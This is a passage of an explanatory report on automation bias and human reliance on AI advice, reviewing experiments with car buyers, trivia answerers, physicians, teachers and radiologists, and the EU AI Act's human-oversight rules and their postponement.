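Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, drew three design goals from Microsoft's studies of the obstacles people face. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* recommends that designers give people a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when to check, and make checking easy. It also acknowledges that over-reliance "isn't a solved problem", and that people may trust an answer more just because it lists sources. Vorvoreanu's plausible explanation, given in her talk, is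 that citations make an answer look like a research paper, so readers feel less need to open them.

### Showing people the parts of the advice

Another way to help people judge an answer is to show them the separate assessments behind it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who had experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, had assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both.

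All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. Half of each group saw written explanations, which made four groups of 60. Three motor experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the partial verdicts agreed and when they conflicted. The table gives each outcome as a share of all trials.

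| What people saw | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 24.2% | 10.9% | 61.8% |
| With partial verdicts | 20.9% | 9.1% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 21.1% | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 17.0% | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| All four groups | 20.8% | 9.7% | 63.9% |

In every 100 trials, the AI's advice was correct in 75. People overrode it in 20.8 of these, so their under-reliance was 20.8 / 75, or about 28%. The advice was wrong in the other 25, and people followed it in 15.3 of these, so their over-reliance was 15.3 / 25, or about 61%. People decided correctly in 63.9 trials, following correct advice in 54.2 and overriding wrong advice in 9.7. They would have been correct in 75 if they had always followed the AI.

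People in this experiment relied on the AI both too much and too little. For each wrong AI answer they corrected, they replaced more than two right ones with wrong answers. Given how often they rejected right advice, they would have had to catch more than 83% of the wrong advice to beat the AI, but they caught 39%. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together also did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their own study had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the AI helped these people.

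The group with the most information made the best decisions because its members agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They followed 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% for people who saw only the combined verdict, but they caught only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%, so they were no better at telling right advice from wrong. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the extra information would have made them less accurate.

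The partial verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed. People who saw them agree followed 80.0% of the right advice, against 70.8% for people who did not see them, but caught only 25.0% of the wrong advice, against 37.5%. The researchers had designed the experiment so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right, but participants had no way of knowing this, and two matching opinions are usually better evidence than one. They are weaker evidence when both come from the same model, which can make the same mistake twice. When the partial verdicts conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. Ignoring the conflict was not an error here, because it did not indicate whether the advice was right either. The experiment does not show whether people would heed a conflict that did predict mistakes.

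Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they caught fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues caution that this does not show that people were telling good advice from bad. The result resembles the one from 2021, although GPT-5.1 is far more capable than RoBERTa. It also fits the argument about the effort of checking. An explanation that a car's mileage justifies its price gives the buyer a reason to agree, but he still has to know what such cars sell for to check it.

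Participants received a fixed payment whatever they answered, so they had little reason to make that effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people over-relied less when they could earn more for accurate answers, so someone spending their own money on a car might well follow less than 61% of the wrong advice.

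## Reliance on language-model assistants, 2025 and 2026

GPT-5.1 did one narrow job in the used-car experiment, much as a cockpit aid does. Most people use such models as general assistants, which are harder to check than older aids. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver gave little besides a position, which the officers could have checked against a second receiver. An assistant will explain a blood test, redraft a contract and settle an argument about a film in the same fluent prose, and users usually have no second source at hand to check its answers against.

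A user can check one model's answer against another's, but both models can get the same question wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on six questions about small visual details in films. The models often answered five of the questions correctly, but all three failed on the sixth, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. A user could not have told from the question that the models would fail on it.

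Assistants also give little warning that they may be wrong. UC Irvine (2025) noted that ChatGPT and similar tools did not indicate their confidence by default, so a wrong answer could look as certain as a right one. Marcoccia and colleagues still describe language models as tending not to express uncertainty.

This makes it hard to apply Moray's rule for when checking is worthwhile, because the user needs to know roughly how often the aid fails. An officer could in principle learn the failure rate of a GPS receiver, but an assistant's failure rate differs for every kind of question, so months of good recipes are poor evidence that it will give correct drug doses. The effort of checking varies as much, from spending a minute looking up a quotation to reading the whole of a report that the assistant has summarized. As with Skitka's aid, omissions are even harder to catch, because if an assistant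 misses a harmful clause in a contract, its answer contains nothing about the clause for the user to check.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice record only right and wrong answers, but Marcoccia and colleagues also counted how often people declined to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered the six film questions and could always say that they did not know. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model. The researchers had chosen the questions because the model got them wrong almost every time.

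In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The live model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers. In the repeat, the shares were 44% and 3%, the largest difference in the series.

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with access to it answered only 9.2% correctly. But in the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised the average rating in this no-money condition from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

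Three of the experiments also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The table shows results from the experiment that reminded them of the payments with every question. The last column is the remainder after the other two.

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
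| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants without AI were slightly below that threshold, at about 46% of the questions they chose to answer, while those with AI were right on about 17%. The averages imply a loss of about 6 cents a question with AI and half a cent without it.

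Payment helped a little. People consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they gave more right answers. Payment had a similar effect in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But the sums in this study were tiny, and larger ones might have closed more of the gap. The researchers had also predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no such difference.

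In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries often do in search engines. Without payment, the share of questions that participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, so advice can have this effect even when people do not seek it out.

### What wrong advice alone can show

Because the AI's advice was wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't mean that people had learned the right answer, as it might with a good assistant. The AI also did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge. In the unpaid half of the table, the share of right answers fell by 17 points, so some people must have given up right answers they would have found alone.

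Marcoccia and colleagues go further and argue that participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. This claim is too strong, because whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person has reason to expect. The participants presumably did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model. Someone whose own assistant usually answers film questions correctly could reasonably rely on the model here and still do badly, just as a sensible schedule of checks sometimes misses a failure.

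Because the experiment included no right advice, it could not measure under-reliance or show whether people follow good advice more readily than bad. The results also don't show the net effect of having an assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that people would answer correctly 90% of the time when the advice was right, and do as badly as they did here when it was wrong. Access would then raise the share of right answers once the assistant was right on a little under a quarter of the questions. But people would still give many more wrong answers than they would without it, because hardly anyone declines to answer when they have an assistant, and in medicine or law a wrong answer can do more damage than none. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

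### Physicians and planted errors

People may also take less care with film trivia than with work in their own profession. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Half the physicians received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

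Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

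The errors affected only three of the six cases. If the physicians did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, their first choice was right about 62% of the time on the three flawed ones. Most of them therefore did not simply copy the advice. Someone who copied all of it would have been right on about half the cases, well below this group's 76.1%. In the other group, nearly one first choice in ten was wrong even though error-free advice was available.

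All the physicians had taken the 20-hour training course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that substantial automation bias remained after it.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, raised the more basic objection that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may make the same kind of error, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

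A group without advice would help to interpret the 14 points, which combine the harm done by bad advice with the loss of help from good advice, but it would not settle the objection. To do that, a trial would have to give other physicians the same errors in the same words, attributed to a colleague or a reference work. If scores fell further under the AI label, the difference would measure the effect specific to automation, while an equal fall would mean there was no such effect. The trial should also present sound advice under both labels, since physicians might discount everything a machine tells them, good or bad.

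Such a design is practical with working doctors. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a diagnostic signal about urinary tract infections, presented to some as an AI prediction and to others as a dipstick test result with the same accuracy.

The objection concerns the explanation more than the danger, because a patient is no better off if a colleague's error would have misled the doctor equally. But the explanation affects the remedy, since a course on the failings of AI is too narrow if physicians too readily accept any confident written opinion.

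In 2026 the same team tested nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, on 72 physicians. Tests of this remedy, like tests of cognitive forcing, need to score responses to sound and flawed advice separately.

### The same mistake from a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The mark was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing anything about the AI.

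The outcome measure was the difference between the teacher's own mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off.

| Error in the suggested mark | Points off, "colleague" | Points off, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 22% after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, while the raw averages differ by 14%. They found no significant difference for the lenient mark, but this is weak evidence that the AI label had no effect, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a 0.4-point increase in the distance to a 0.6-point reduction.

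These results partly support both sides of the argument about the physicians. The label changed what teachers did in the harsh case, so the source of an error can matter. But teachers were already 1.39 points off when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, and the AI label added only 0.2 to 0.3. Much of the problem may therefore come from seeing a suggested mark, whoever suggested it. The size of that effect is hard to estimate because no group marked the same work without a suggestion, and some teachers wrote that they consider illness or a difficult home life when they grade.

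It is less clear why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility. However, teachers in their study rated the AI as less able than a human marker in both versions. They gave these ratings after marking the work, so the ratings may partly be a justification for a decision they had already made.

The extra deference appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they are little evidence that people at ease with AI supervise it better. The checklist also made the correct mark unusually easy to find. Real marking is more ambiguous, which might make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement.

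### When deferring is the better policy

Professionals sometimes give AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent, which overstates how much it means when the two agree. Warning these radiologists about automation bias could well have worsened their performance by leading them to give the predictions even less weight.

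Ignoring advice does more harm as the adviser improves. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and debate them. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

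Suppose a physician and the AI each diagnose 100 of the hard cases, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI would be right in about 53 cases, and only the physician in about 6, so when just one of them is right, it is the AI roughly nine times in ten. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, the odds favour the AI even more. A physician who overrode the AI at every disagreement would lose most of its benefit. One who always deferred to it would be wrong in 17 cases, which an experimenter would count as over-reliance, even though no policy based only on the two diagnoses could be expected to do better.

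This is the impossible task that Bainbridge described. Disagreement alone is a poor reason to override such a system, but information it lacked, such as something the patient said in the corridor, is a better one. Agarwal and colleagues found that such contextual information improved radiologists' performance.

The 36% understates what a hospital can do. Park Jeong-min's Korean news report *의사보다 낫네* (2026) relayed an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. The hard test used 304 published cases, which do not represent a typical day in a clinic. Physicians and the AI also worked separately, so the comparison cannot show how a physician would use the AI's advice. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

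### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must also supply them in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely automatically or too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article emphasizes this risk for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions.

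Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification matters because Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, made as many errors as people working alone.

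Requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Training about the errors themselves helped Skitka's crews, but the physicians in Pakistan still did worse with flawed advice after their course. A regulator would also struggle to establish whether an overseer was aware of the bias when making a decision. It would be easier to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch, provided that someone also counts the sound advice they reject. The article has no equivalent warning about under-reliance, the mistake that Agarwal's radiologists made.

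*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism is stronger for context than for design, since Article 14 requires suitable interfaces and allows for measures that the organization using the system must carry out. But a provider cannot control how many cases a hospital gives each doctor in an hour, and competing work made people miss failures in the 1993 experiments.

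None of these duties apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.
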